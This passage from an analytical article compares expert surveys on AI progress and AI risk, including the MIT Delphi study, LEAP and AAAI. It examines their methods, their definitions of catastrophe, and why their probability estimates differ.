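AAAI's best-known question has a similar problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the 51%, because a researcher can expect AGI to come from new methods. It also doesn't imply slow progress, since someone who expects a new method in 2027 and AGI in 2030 could also have answered "very unlikely".

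TechSpot's article on the survey claimed that the performance of leading models had plateaued. Scores since then suggest otherwise, including a rise from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 on the FrontierMath test. It is harder to say whether AAAI's respondents were wrong, because AI companies have used both greater computing power and new training methods, and people could argue about which of these count as "current approaches". LEAP's written resolution criteria are meant to prevent such arguments.

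Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% compared with 10%). Although the question was vague and respondents may have meant different things by AGI, their answers suggest two different outlooks among researchers.

### Three rounds of anonymous feedback

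The MIT study of AI risks falls somewhere between a one-off survey and a panel. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds. This is the Delphi method, and it worked as follows:

1. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about and could explain their ratings.
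2. In October, the team showed them charts of everyone's ratings, along with comments that had no names attached. The experts could then revise their answers.
3. In November, the team repeated the process with the October results. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

Anonymity makes it harder for famous experts to sway the others through their reputation, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The comments can also correct misunderstandings. LEAP's panelists gave different forecasts for AI-discovered drugs partly because they disagreed about which drugs counted. Under the Delphi method, they could have noticed this and revised their answers.

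Feedback cannot fix every unclear question. One expert asked whether to count all the harm a biased system does, or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a statistical formula for kidney function that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so those patients miss out on transplants. The number of deaths to blame on the formula depends on what doctors would have used instead.

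The participants were specialists in AI risk. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on other experts' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

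### Eighteen risks above 10%

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario and once for a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it met any one of several thresholds, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

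| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The count of 18 is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so even this risk might fall below 10%. Some averages are also based on few experts' ratings, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. For example, only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm.

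The probabilities of these risks also cannot simply be added together. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. The team did not ask for this combined probability and thinks the risks are probably correlated.

The answer format may have raised the estimates. An expert with no idea how severe a risk is might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. Even someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely might put 5 points on it instead of a fraction of a point. This might help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk, even with precautions.

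Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the result as a 20% chance that AI would either acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". But an expert thinking of $100 billion in fraud losses, with no deaths, could have given the same answer.

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and cite US guidelines on dam safety. That comparison goes too far, because engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failing from the records of thousands of dams, whereas Saeri and colleagues caution that their own figures summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated estimates of how often such events would happen. The results are still a good reason to investigate these risks further.

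The study is more reliable when it reports opinions about responsibility. The experts mostly held developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, including regulators, responsible for addressing the risks. They thought users and other affected people were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that more data would not settle disagreements about responsibility, because these are largely about values. A forecasting panel would have no outcome to score the answers against.

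### Changing an answer after hearing from others

Suppose an expert gives dangerous AI capabilities a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A month later she sees that the average answer is 20%, reads a comment pointing out how severe the harm must be to count, and lowers her answer to 25%. She could do this even if nothing had changed in AI, because she may have found the comment persuasive, realised that she had misread the scale, or not wanted to be so far from the average.

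Events matter much more when people revise their answers in a panel. LEAP's experts raised their expected level for AI on the technology scale by 0.20 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. They had seen nine months of AI news by then, although practice and the panel's published results may also have influenced them.

News could also affect answers in a Delphi study, since an important new model can come out within even a month. To separate the effect of news from that of feedback, a team could let half of its experts answer again without seeing the feedback. If the average fell by 8 points among experts who saw the feedback and by 2 points among those who did not, feedback would account for about 6 points of the drop.

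In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time and probably reduced random changes. But it may also have led some experts to keep answers they would not have given again on a blank form.

After three rounds, the MIT experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic harm. Closer agreement would not prove that the answers had become more accurate, because people can copy one another's mistakes.

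### One million deaths or 800 million

LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance of AI directly causing a global catastrophe, defined as more than 800 million deaths, by the end of 2030. The MIT experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, but the MIT definition has a lower threshold of 1 million deaths and also includes harms that kill nobody.

LEAP's other forecasts show roughly how much the definitions matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a "major harm event" (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 15.5% by 2031, so the same panel's probability is about 52 times as high under the looser definition. That is close to the 72-fold gap between the two studies.

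A major harm event has a lower threshold than an MIT catastrophe in one respect, because 50 deaths are enough. To estimate the effect of the death threshold alone, suppose the probability falls by the same factor each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million takes about 7.2 tenfold increases, so a 52-fold fall in probability means dividing by about 1.73 for each increase. Going from one million deaths to 800 million takes 2.9 tenfold increases, so the probability would fall by a factor of about 4.9.

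| Threshold | Source | Probability by 2030 or 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 800 million deaths | LEAP | 0.3% |
| At least one million deaths | Estimate from LEAP's forecasts | About 1.5% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | LEAP | About 15.5% |
| More than one million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm | MIT, dangerous capabilities only | 21.5% |

If the MIT experts were thinking only of deaths, the definitions would explain a roughly fivefold difference, leaving a difference of about fifteenfold unexplained. If they were thinking mainly of money, the definitions could explain nearly all of the gap, and democratic collapse and mass surveillance could account for the rest. The ratings alone do not show which kind of harm each expert had in mind.

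The financial threshold may be especially easy to reach. The MIT team first set it at $10 billion but raised it to $100 billion after test participants pointed out that some kinds of damage already exceed the lower amount every year. Even $100 billion may not be extraordinary if experts added up five years of losses. LEAP's forecasts for slow AI progress imply that Americans will report roughly $170 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime between 2026 and 2030. If AI were responsible for 60% of that, its share would pass the threshold even without one dramatic event.

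The MIT team also reports averages, while LEAP reports medians. A few very high answers can raise an average without moving the median. The MIT data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians. Because the studies' definitions and summaries differ so much, the gap between 0.3% and 21.5% is weak evidence that the MIT experts are more pessimistic than LEAP's.

### What each survey can support

Dreksler et al. and Saeri et al. both recommend studies that track opinion over time. The table shows what conclusions their surveys and the others can support without such follow-up.

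| Survey | Design | Population | Can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donovan and colleagues | One-off survey, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers in 92 countries | Comparisons of worries and values between groups of researchers |
| Dreksler and colleagues | One-off survey, May 2024 | 582 authors from six leading venues and 825 US adults | Comparisons of attitudes to AI with subjective experience, but not reliable dates for its arrival |
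| Pew Research Center | One-off surveys, with the public's in August 2024 | 1,013 US-based AI experts and 5,410 US adults | Comparisons between these experts and the US public |
| AAAI | One-off survey for a panel that worked from 2024 to 2025 | 475 researchers, mostly academics | Respondents' research priorities, but not a date for AGI |
| Saeri and colleagues | Three Delphi rounds, September–November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | Comparisons of risks and the experts' reasons, but not calibrated probabilities |
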